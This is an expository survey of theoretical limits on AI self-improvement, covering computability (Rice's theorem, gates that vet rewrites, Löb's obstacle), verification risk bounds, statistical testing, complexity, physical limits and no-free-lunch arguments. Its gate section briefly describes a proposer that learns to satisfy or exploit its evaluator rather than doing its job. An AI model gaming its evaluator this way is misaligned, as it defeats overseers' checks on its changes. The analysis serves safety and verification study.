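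The other theorem is that a program that can write any given text into any given part of its code must contain a description of itself. This assumes that nothing outside the program supplies it with its own code, but on an ordinary computer a program can open the file that contains it. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a program depends on external support and is not autonomous. The theorem also applies only to programs with complete freedom to edit themselves, which is much more freedom than improvement needs. A program that could change only its search routine might still improve a great deal.

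Self-description is not enough for improvement either. The trivial counter that satisfies Mahoney's definition contains a full description of itself and writes successors forever, but it never gets better at writing them.

### Hall's question about universality

Once a machine is universal, additions to its design can make it faster but don't let it compute anything new. Hall asks whether learning machines have a comparable threshold, a level of capability above which a program can improve itself without limit. A program that can build its equal might still fall short of this threshold. For example, people might one day build a machine as intelligent as a person, and that machine might build another, without people or the machine being able to build anything more intelligent.

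Hall agrees that many learning programs have stalled, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. The "bootstrap fallacy" is to generalise from these cases to all possible programs. Animals seem to support the generalisation, since they learn only up to a clear ceiling, and chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. There is also a theoretical argument that any system that learns fast enough to be useful would be limited, because fast learning requires strong built-in assumptions, which restrict what the system can learn.

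On the other side, Hall points out that Solomonoff's ideal predictor can find any regularity in its data, and that there seems to be no barrier to approximating it ever more closely. He also cites evolution, which continued past single-celled life even though each new structure gives it more possibilities to search through, and it might have been expected to stall there, as AM stalled.

Hall finds the argument from science most compelling. Individual scientists forget, become set in their ways and die, but the scientific community can replace its assumptions when they fail, and there is no apparent limit to what it can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it, although the average individual may fall just short. He also expects progress to be slower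 than some fear, because unlimited feedback would require a community of machines at the level of research scientists.

A few centuries of progress can't establish that progress has no limit, and Hall's comparison with universal machines is less exact than it appears. If time doesn't matter, the threshold is very low, because a short program can already run every other program in turn. Scientists differ from that program because they find useful ideas within a human lifetime, and Turing's notion of universality doesn't account for speed. The scientific community is also an open system, with telescopes, laboratories and a steady supply of new students. Its record is therefore evidence about learning from the world, and doesn't settle how far an isolated program could go.

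## Whether a program can tell that a rewrite is an improvement

A program that rewrites itself needs some way to recognise a better version among many worse ones. Computability theory rules out a method that does this perfectly for every program, but it allows many imperfect ones.

### Rice's theorem

A property of a program is behavioural if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input and on whether it stops. "Sorts every list correctly" is behavioural, while "is shorter than 1,000 lines" and "finishes within a million steps" are not. Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property.

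The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program sorts every list correctly. Take any program M and build a program Q that first runs M, ignores whatever M prints, and then sorts its input by a standard method. If M stops, Q sorts every list correctly. If M runs forever, Q never starts sorting. The checker's result for Q would therefore show whether M stops, and no program can determine that for every M.

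Yampolskiy lists the theorem among the obstacles to self-improvement, but he overstates it when he says that it is impossible to test whether an arbitrarily chosen program has a property such as being very intelligent. As with the halting problem, the theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about all programs. It doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, or a procedure that is right about many programs and answers "don't know" about the rest. A self-improving program can also avoid the hard cases by writing only code that it can analyse. For example, it could choose its changes from a list of replacements that never alter a program's output. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem.

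### A proposer and a gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* applies this kind of reasoning to self-improvement. In its model, a proposer suggests a candidate q to replace the current program p. A gate examines both programs and must always stop and either accept or reject q. The gate could be a set of tests, an automated code reviewer or a model trained to predict quality.

The main theorem uses a deliberately simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than the current program. The theorem is that no gate that always stops can both accept every improvement and reject every other candidate. A gate can meet either requirement alone by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

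To prove this, let p be a program that prints 0, and let q do the following on input 0:

1. Obtain its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible.
2. Run the gate on p and q.
3. Print 0 if the gate accepts q, and print 1 if the gate rejects it.

If the gate accepts q, then q prints 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q prints 1 and the gate missed an improvement. The same construction works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another.

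A gate has to judge every candidate. A second theorem concerns a less demanding task, in which a search procedure can read the proposer's code and only has to return one improvement if the proposer offers any. This is also impossible in general. In the proof, the proposer offers one candidate followed by endless copies of p. That candidate runs the search procedure, prints 0 if the procedure selects it, and prints 1 otherwise. The procedure therefore either returns something that is not an improvement or misses the only improvement on the list.

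Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always stops, and gives the right verdict with a probability of at least 2/3. For any particular p and q, the number of tosses is bounded, so an ordinary program can try every possible sequence of tosses and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. If it accepts q exactly when that probability is at least 1/2, it is a perfect gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out. Dividing the work among several programs doesn't help either, because one program can simulate them all.

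The model includes only computable procedures, so the theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, though a person could also make mistakes.

### How much depends on candidates that react to the gate

The candidates in these proofs are unusual because each one is good only if the gate rejects it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* presents them as the formal counterpart of a familiar practical failure, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing its job. It also notes that the construction fails if the proposer cannot learn about the gate.

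The impossibility remains even when no candidate uses a gate. Consider candidates that each contain one polynomial equation, try whole numbers in turn, and print 1 if they find a solution. If its equation has a solution, such a candidate improves on a program that prints 0; otherwise it does not. In 1970 the mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can determine for every such equation whether it has a solution, so no gate can be right about all these candidates. The search theorem follows in the same way, from a proposer that offers one of these candidates and then endless copies of p.

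Both theorems therefore depend on unlimited running time, not on candidates that react to the verdict. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes its first theorem as close to a restatement of Rice's. Self-reference adds a method for constructing, from any gate's code, a specific candidate on which that gate fails. This matters in practice because a proposer that can predict the gate can search for its mistakes instead of exploiting them only by chance. Keeping the gate secret may let fewer bad rewrites through, but it can't make the gate perfect.

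### Time limits and finite lists

A test can tell without error whether a rewrite is an improvement if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, T. The proposer may offer at most B candidates and has a limited time to produce each one. The search procedure runs the current program and each candidate for up to T steps and returns the first candidate that scores higher. It always stops, and it always compares the time-limited scores correctly. The limits can vary from program to program if the procedure can compute them before it starts.

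The self-referential candidate is now harmless. To react to the verdict, it would have to run the whole search, which takes more than T steps because the search runs other programs for up to T steps each. It exceeds its time limit and scores 0, so the procedure correctly rejects it.

This guarantee can require a lot of computation. Testing a million candidates for a trillion steps each takes up to 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps a second. The time limit can also hide losses that build up over many rewrites. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first program solves all of them, but too slowly to count, so its score is 0. The next version solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all. Its score rises to 1, although it now solves only nine tasks. After five rewrites of this kind, the program has a score of 5 but can no longer solve the other five tasks at any speed.

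Whether this is a loss depends on the purpose. If nobody would wait longer than the time limit, the last version is the best. If slow answers are also valuable, *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends an occasional test with a longer limit, which would reveal the decline.

### Gates that require proofs

Another option is to accept only candidates that come with a proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. Checking a proof is mechanical and always ends, so the gate never accepts a bad candidate if its axioms are true and its checker works. However, it will miss infinitely many improvements. In the simple model above, p may score 0 because it runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that never stops. If p is seen to stop and print 0, the proposer can state how many steps q needs to print 1, and the gate can run q for that long. The gate can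 still accept infinitely many other improvements.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working gate of this type. It protects an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules can change while it runs. One accepted rewrite allows a number to stand where a function should be, so that (2 3 4) means 2 × 3 × 4 and gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The rewrite came with a machine-checked proof that it extends the language without changing what already worked. The gate refused another rewrite that would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it. An untrusted language model can propose the rewrites, since only the small proof checker has to be correct. However, the gate certifies only that a rewrite preserves existing behaviour, so it would also accept extensions that have no use.

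A gate that requires proofs has particular trouble with a successor that will also act on proofs. Suppose a program acts only if it can prove in some formal system that the action is safe, and its proposed successor would use the same system. The program can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so it would need to prove that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that if a system can prove that its having a proof of S would make S true, it can already prove S. A system that could prove this condition for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 1 = 2. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle, in work that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced. The obstacle rules out only a general proof that the system is reliable,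 so the program can still prove that a particular change, such as a faster sorting routine, leaves its outputs the same. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying program could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

### Certifying general intelligence

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring, and a budget of computing time, memory and other resources. It claims that no procedure can correctly determine which agents meet such a definition. It concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they require a program to certify that it, or its successor, is generally intelligent.

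The resource budget undermines this argument. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run for any length of time, but a checker can run an agent that must finish each task within a fixed budget. With a finite list of tasks and exact scoring rules, the checker can calculate whether the agent passes. With an infinite list and known probabilities, it can work through the tasks until the remaining ones are too improbable to change the result. This fails only if the agent's performance is exactly at the pass mark. The calculation may take far too long to carry out, but that does not make the question undecidable.

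### A limit on total risk

Even a gate with a small error rate will eventually accept a harmful rewrite if it keeps running and its error rate stays the same. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk finite and still accept an unlimited number of safe changes. At step n, let rₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and aₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the gate examines, then under certain conditions

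aₙ ≤ C rₙᵝ,

where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. A gate that becomes stricter about unsafe changes must therefore also reject more of the safe ones. For example, if rₙ is 1/n² and β is 3/4, aₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n¹·⁵. Both sums are then finite, so the gate eventually all but stops accepting changes. The result holds when the risk falls like a power of n greater than 1. It can fail for some risks that decline more slowly but still have a finite sum.

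In Scrivens's main example, the gate receives one number for each change. The numbers for safe and unsafe changes follow separate bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Suppose each of a million steps offers one safe and one unsafe change. If the gate may accept one unsafe change on average over the whole run, it can accept only about 87 safe ones. A gate that accepted half the safe changes and no unsafe ones would accept 500,000.

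Scrivens proposes a gate that achieves this by calculating how far the program's parameters can move before its behaviour could become unsafe, and accepting only smaller moves. It avoids the limit because all changes within that distance are safe, so there is no overlap. But if the distance is always measured from the original program, the gate can accept endless changes without letting the program move beyond that distance. Further progress requires a new safety calculation for a later version.

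The limit also assumes that the overlap stays roughly the same. If the overlap comes from noisy measurements, the gate can reduce it by measuring each change several times. Averaging 25 independent measurements puts the centres of the two curves five standard deviations apart, and the same total risk then allows almost 600,000 safe changes.

### The cost of statistical testing

In practice, developers usually run the old and new versions on a sample of tasks and compare the results. Such a test will sometimes be wrong, but a program can still improve. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* proves this for small neural networks that check their own reasoning, if their checking errors stay within certain bounds.

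When good rewrites are rare, even a fairly low rate of wrong acceptances can cancel out all the gains. Suppose 10 out of every 100 rewrites raise a program's score by one point and the other 90 lower it by one point. If a gate accepts 80 per cent of the good rewrites and 5 per cent of the bad ones, the program gains 8 points and loses 4.5, a net improvement. If the gate accepts 10 per cent of the bad rewrites instead, the program loses 9 points and ends up worse.

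Small improvements are expensive to detect. Suppose each version attempts n independent tasks and succeeds at a rate of about s. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates, which indicates how much it varies by chance, is √(2s(1 − s)/n). For a true difference of d to equal two standard errors, each version needs

n = 8s(1 − s) / d²

tasks. To tell a success rate of 50 per cent from one of 51 per cent, this gives about 20,000 tasks per version. A difference of ten percentage points needs only about 200, while a tenth of a point needs about two million. If a task takes an hour, 20,000 of them take more than two years of computing time, although many can run in parallel.

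Even with 20,000 tasks, a real gain of one point will reach the threshold of two standard errors only about half the time. Raising this to 80 per cent takes about 40,000 tasks. Rewrites that make no difference also pass by luck about 2.3 per cent of the time, so a program that tries 1,000 of them will accept about 23. The program can use a stricter threshold, and the number of tasks it needs rises slowly as the threshold tightens. If only one useless rewrite in a million may pass, a one-point gain has an even chance of acceptance with about 113,000 tasks. A program with a steady supply of new tasks could therefore use slightly more of them at each step, keep its total risk of accepting useless rewrites finite, and continue to accept improvements of this size.

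Running both versions on the same tasks can considerably reduce the number of tasks needed. If the new version succeeds where the old one fails on 3 per cent of tasks, and fails where the old one succeeds on 2 per cent, the difference is again one percentage point. But both versions get the same result on the other 95 per cent, which removes most of the random variation, so about 2,000 tasks are enough.

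These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, represent the work the program will do, and measure the right quantity. If a program uses the same tasks to choose one rewrite after another, it will increasingly select versions that happen to suit those tasks, and its measured success rate will overstate its real one.

A program can also test several rewrites together. Confirming a single rewrite that adds a tenth of a point would take about two million tasks per version, but a hundred such rewrites with a combined gain of ten points could be confirmed with about 200. But a combined test doesn't show which rewrites helped, so harmful ones can remain if the others outweigh them.

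## Limits from computational hardness and physics

A program with a perfect test for improvements could still run out of useful ones if the problems it works on are hard for every possible program. Planning routes, drawing up timetables and proving theorems all seem to need time that grows exponentially with the size of the task. If so, even a much better program could handle only slightly larger tasks, and self-improvement would soon stop being worthwhile.

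### P, NP and the worst case

A problem belongs to the class P if some program can solve every instance of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size n, such as n² or n³. It belongs to NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. As of late November 2026, no one had settled whether every problem in NP is also in P, though most computer scientists expect that some are not.

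The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. One of them is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can take values that meet every condition on a list. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The table gives the largest n that a computer could handle in a day with this method and with two faster ones, ignoring overheads.

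| Steps per second | 2ⁿ steps | 1.31ⁿ steps | n² steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billion | 46 | 118 | 9.3 million |
| Two billion | 47 | 121 | 13 million |
| A million billion | 66 | 170 | 9.3 billion |

Doubling the computer's speed lets exhaustive search handle one more variable, and a millionfold increase adds only 20. Better methods help more. The best known randomised methods for 3-SAT, in which each condition involves three variables, need roughly 1.31ⁿ steps at worst for n variables, which raises the limit from 46 variables to 118 for the same number of steps. Nobody knows a method for satisfiability that needs only n² steps.

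Even if P and NP differ, 3-SAT might not take exponential time, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The exponential time hypothesis is the separate conjecture that it does. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic also put forward a proof, and on 7 November both proofs were still under expert review, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that an instance must have about 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store, before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. If the proof is correct, the hardness argument loses its most precise premise, but no practical task becomes easier.

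### Arguments from hardness

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expects machines to surpass human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence will then grow exponentially. He raises the possibility of diminishing returns, and points out that even exponential growth in performance can't keep up with a problem whose difficulty grows faster. He accepts that most hardness results concern the worst case, and that AI programs often get by with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, so there will be problems that a superhuman program can't solve well, even approximately.

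Suppose each condition in a satisfiability problem involves three different true-or-false variables and rules out one of their eight possible combinations. Setting each variable by a coin toss then meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no fast program, however intelligent, can guarantee to beat that fraction by any fixed margin, even when some assignment of the variables would meet every condition.

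Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that if P and NP differ, some problems can only ever be solved approximately, and better solutions will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence. The second claim doesn't follow, because a better method can help more than faster hardware. In the table, the better method adds 72 variables to the largest problem that can be solved, while a computer a million times faster adds 20.

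He also cites proofs that re-optimisation is as hard as optimisation. For example, finding the shortest round trip through 101 cities is still hard when one already knows the shortest trip through 100 of them. If a fast method could always add a city to a shortest trip and keep it shortest, a program could start with three cities and add the rest one at a time, solving the whole problem quickly. The proof applies only to perfect solutions. If distances obey the usual rules of geometry, inserting the new city next to its nearest neighbour lengthens the old trip by at most twice the distance between them, which is often good enough.

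A self-improving program must also decide how much time to spend on each task. According to Yampolskiy, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that dividing time among programs whose answers improve the longer they run is NP-complete. He infers that writing a self-improving program is probably NP-complete too. This inference is weak because a program can improve without dividing its time perfectly. For example, if each task yields its value only after a fixed amount of time, choosing the best set of tasks for a limited period is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete, but fast methods can get within one per cent of the best possible total.

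### Replies from practice

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the argument as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes such as NP-complete.
2. Any program can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best program will therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
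5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern considers all of these questionable or false. The first two treat the worst instances of a problem as typical. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but programs have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had found a trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold has argued that some mathematical problems will always be too complicated for computers, and he mentions chess and Go as the most impressive achievements of AI so far. Gwern points out that these games are hard in exactly the sense Myhrvold means.

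People can also change a problem to avoid the hard part. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor.

Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two programs in the same class can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude. In the same running time, a program that is a thousand times faster can handle instances about 32 times larger if the work grows as n², but instances with only about ten more variables if it grows as 2ⁿ.

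Gwern disputes the later premises by arguing that small advantages often decide contests. A shipping company that cuts its costs by one or two per cent may beat its rivals, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. A player who wins 55 per cent of games against an opponent, with no draws, will win a match of 1,000 games more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This is a good answer to the claim that AI will have little effect on the world, but it has less bearing on self-improvement, because beating a rival does not by itself make the next rewrite easier to find.

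In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018), Yampolskiy answers Walsh and, in effect, his own earlier survey. He reaches similar conclusions to Walsh but considers a singularity more likely. He notes that diminishing gains can still add up without limit, and that a superintelligent program doesn't have to solve undecidable problems because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

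Yampolskiy is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers or other new kinds of machine would avoid most of the limits. The best general quantum method for searching 2ⁿ possibilities takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. At a billion steps a second, this would raise the one-day limit from 46 variables to 92, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

### Where hardness still matters

These replies defeat the claim that hardness prevents large gains in general. They don't apply to problems in which typical instances are hard and a nearly correct answer is useless. Guessing a random 256-bit encryption key seems to be such a problem. A guess with 255 correct bits looks no better than any other wrong guess, so heuristics can't tell which guesses are closer, and trying keys a million times faster helps only as much as shortening the key by about 20 bits. Nobody has proved that modern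 ciphers have no weaknesses. Basu and Sabin note that AI could find shortcuts in the mathematics behind encryption even if P and NP differ, though by late November 2026 no AI had publicly broken a widely used modern cipher.

Computational limits on self-improvement depend partly on whether searching for better programs is hard, like code-breaking, or more manageable, like route planning. Finding a program of at most n bits that passes a given set of tests within a suitable time limit is a problem in NP, because running a candidate is enough to check it. A practical, fast method for solving all NP problems would therefore find such programs quickly. Basu and Sabin include the design of future AI systems among the work such a method could transform, but they caution that a proof that P equals NP might not supply a method fast enough to use.

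If P and NP differ, no fast method can find a suitable program every time. But a program that passes a few more tests than the last one is usually useful, and human programmers find such programs regularly. In this respect, program design is more like planning a route than finding a cryptographic key, though a particular breakthrough might still be as hard to find as a key.

In one sense, computational hardness guarantees room for improvement. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time program for satisfiability fails on infinitely many instances, so a successor can always do better by storing the answer to one of them. The existence of hard problems therefore can't by itself end a series of improvements, although each gain of this kind is tiny.

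### Blum's speedup theorem

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another program is exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. If the first program takes 2ᵗ steps on a large enough input, the second takes at most t, a third takes at most about log t, and so on.

The series can continue forever because the running times start out so large. In one version of the construction, the first program takes roughly a tower of n twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) on input n. The next takes a tower of n − 1 twos. For n = 10, five speedups still leave a tower of five twos, a number with 19,729 digits.

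Finding the faster programs is a separate problem. Each one contains a finite list of facts that lets it skip part of the work, and no general procedure can compute the right list. Blum later proved that no computable procedure can turn every program for a given problem into a significantly faster one. A self-improving program could therefore get stuck even though a much faster version exists, because its method of rewriting can't find that version.

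Blum invented his problems for the proof, and many practical problems behave differently. In November 2026, OpenAI presented a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the number of steps grows roughly as n√(log n) instead of n log n, and that OpenAI also offered a proof that no algorithm of a certain type can do better. For a billion samples, the new algorithm would need about 5.5 times fewer steps if the constant factors were equal. If the proof holds, further rewrites of this type could improve only the constant factor.

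Constant factors can be enormous. For any problem whose solutions are quick to check, Leonid Levin's universal search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor. It runs all programs in parallel, halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, and checks whatever they print. If the best program is 1,000 bits long, the search may take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as that program. An ordinary program written for the task would be vastly faster than the search, even though the search leaves almost nothing to improve by the usual standard of complexity theory, which ignores constant factors.

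### Physical limits

Physics limits how fast any computer can run, whatever its program. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann argued that a kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h bits a second (about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰), where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. In 2000, Seth Lloyd calculated a limit of about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations a second for a one-kilogram computer, based on how quickly a quantum system with a given energy can change its state. A one-litre computer of that mass could store about 10³¹ bits. To reach the speed limit, it would have to use its entire mass as energy for computation, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees.

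A recent AI chip performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. Even if each counts as a thousand of Lloyd's elementary operations, a chip weighing a few kilograms with its circuit board falls short of his limit by a factor of about 10³², or more than 100 doublings.

Nearly all computers erase information as they work, and a tighter limit applies to them. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at room temperature uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the chip draws 1,000 watts, each operation uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 70 million times as much. An operation may erase hundreds of bits or more, so the room for improvement is less than 70 million-fold, but still large.

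Walsh points out that there is little reason to assume any limits on intelligence lie far beyond human intelligence. Yampolskiy replies that they may be too distant to affect what people would see as an intelligence explosion. Physical limits can't settle this, because they apply to operations per second, and nobody knows how much intelligence a given number of operations can support. They restrict how fast a self-improving program could eventually run, but don't show how many useful rewrites it could find along the way or how difficult each would be.

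A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for the Earth's entire age, could process about 10⁹² bits, which is enough to try every combination of only about 305 true-or-false variables. By contrast, Gwern cites a planning program by Jussi Rintanen that solved a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the planning task into that form.

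## No-free-lunch theorems applied to self-improvement

A planning program can handle millions of variables because its method suits the planning problems that people pose. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, under certain assumptions, every such advantage is offset by an equal disadvantage on other problems. Some have concluded from this that no program can become more capable in general, however often it rewrites itself.

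### Wolpert and Macready's theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready considered searches in which a method tests the points of a finite set X one at a time. The objective function f gives each point x a value f(x) from a finite set Y, and the method learns this value when it tests the point. It may use the values it has seen to choose the next point, but it never tests a point twice. It can't examine how f computes its values, for example by reading a formula for f. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes this as "black-box" search.

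The theorem is that if every function from X to Y is equally likely, any two methods have the same chance of obtaining any given sequence of values in their first m tests. Any score that depends only on those values therefore has the same average for both methods.

The proof counts the functions f that produce a given sequence of values y₁, y₂, …, yₘ. A deterministic method always starts at the same point, so f must have the value y₁ there. That value determines the second point, where f must have the value y₂, and so on. The sequence fixes f at exactly m points and leaves it free everywhere else, so |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce the sequence, whatever the method.

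For example, suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, A, B and C. The table gives the step at which each of two search orders first reaches a 1, for all eight possible functions.

| Values at A, B, C | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Never | Never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
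| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both orders find their first 1 at step one in four cases, at step two in two cases, and at step three in one case. In the remaining case, they never find a 1. The other four orders give the same counts, and so does a method that checks A first and uses the result to choose whether to check B or C next.

Now suppose that the values never fall from A to C. Only four functions remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. The order C, B, A finds a 1 at the first step whenever there is one, so it takes three steps in total, while the order A, B, C takes six. On the four excluded functions, A, B, C takes five steps and C, B, A takes eight, so the two orders take the same total number of steps over all eight functions.

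Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that when all the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods perform alike if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that moving a function's values to different points always gives a function in the set. The restricted set above fails this test, because moving the 1 in 001 can give 010, which is not in the set. Few sets pass. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions do, and with ten points, only 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ do.

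The theorem also needs X to be finite. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), there is almost no equivalent for functions of real numbers. This exception does little to help actual programs, because a computer can distinguish only finitely many numbers.

### The argument against general improvement

Applied to self-improving programs, the argument runs as follows:

1. A program's general ability is its average performance over all possible problems.
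2. All methods have the same average.
3. A rewrite that helps with some problems therefore does equal harm on others.
4. No series of rewrites can make a program better in general.

Even if one accepts this definition of general ability, the argument does not apply to some rewrites. The theorem counts tests, not computing time, so a rewrite that chooses the same points in half the time is a gain on every problem. The theorem also excludes methods that repeat tests. A program that picks points at random and forgets which ones it has tried needs a million tests on average to find a single 1 among a million points. If it keeps a list, it needs about 500,000, and the list does not increase the average number of tests on any function.

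Yampolskiy uses the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that searching all possible designs for a mind is computationally impossible, because nobody has information that would narrow the search. Here the points being searched are program texts, and the value of each is the program's intelligence. The theorems would apply if every assignment of values to texts were equally likely, but a program's value depends on what the program does. Renaming a variable doesn't change that value, and two programs that share a good planning routine are both likely to plan well. A search can also use the program texts themselves instead of treating the programs as black boxes. The search might still take far too long, but the theorems don't show that it can do no better than blind search.

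He also claims that "No change is strictly an improvement", because a gain in one area always means a loss in another, and he asks how one could compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. But a program that contains both, and checks which game it is playing, would match each specialist at its own game and beat it at the other. It would need only some extra memory and a moment for the check. If the theorem requires losses somewhere, they can occur on problems that nobody will ever pose.

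### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

*The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argues that general intelligence does not exist because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no method can beat chance across all possible problems. Chollet held that all intelligence is specialised, as a human's is for being human, and he doubted that a newborn human brain would survive for long in an octopus's body. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem is a trivial statement about random instances of a problem, on which nothing can beat brute-force search.

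Yudkowsky gave a longer answer in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. His main example is predicting coin tosses. If every sequence of tosses is equally likely, the right prediction is always 50-50, even after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the tosses instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

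(M + 1) / (M + N + 2),

so four heads in a row raise the probability from 1/2 to 5/6.

Laplace's rule can do worse than predicting 50-50, but not by much. Suppose we measure a predictor's loss on each toss as log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Over 1,000 tosses, the 50-50 prediction always loses 1,000 bits. Laplace's rule loses about 10 bits if every toss is heads, and about 1,005 in its worst case, an even split between heads and tails. Its loss can therefore be about 990 bits lower than that of the 50-50 prediction, but at most about 5 bits higher.

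Yudkowsky uses examples like this to rank predictors by generality. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent suits one coin. Laplace's rule suits a coin with any bias, but if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the probability it gives heads only approaches one third. A person would notice the pattern and soon predict every toss. Solomonoff's ideal predictor would learn any pattern that a reasonably short program can generate. None of these beats 50-50 on average over all possible sequences, but in a universe with regularities, each is more general than the one before.

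Human intelligence is general in the same sense. People can work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the regularities they rely on also hold there. They also learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and Yudkowsky expects they could learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console.

This answers Chollet's use of the theorem, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and Yudkowsky says he is not trying to show that. Part of Chollet's point still holds, because intelligence is always relative to some range of problems, which his 2019 measure of intelligence takes into account. Yudkowsky accepts this but considers the human range very broad.

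### What the uniform average assumes

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, illustrate the uniform average with the colour of the sky. If every history of sky colours is equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies do not make blue more likely than green tomorrow. A uniform average gives nearly all its weight to patternless functions, because most functions, like most strings, can't be compressed much.

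The theorems also appear in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), which models the conditions for runaway growth in AI. In this model, a learner's error after N examples may be unable to fall faster than N⁻ʳ. If r is 1/2, halving the error takes at least four times as much data. Without structure in the data, r can be arbitrarily close to zero, and at r = 0.01 halving the error takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ times as much. This counts against accelerating self-improvement only if the data lack structure.

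Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems recommend a uniform average. He regards it as a tool for comparing methods. If P(f) is the probability of meeting the function f, and S(a, f) is the score of method a on f, then the method's average score is

Σ P(f) S(a, f), summed over all f.

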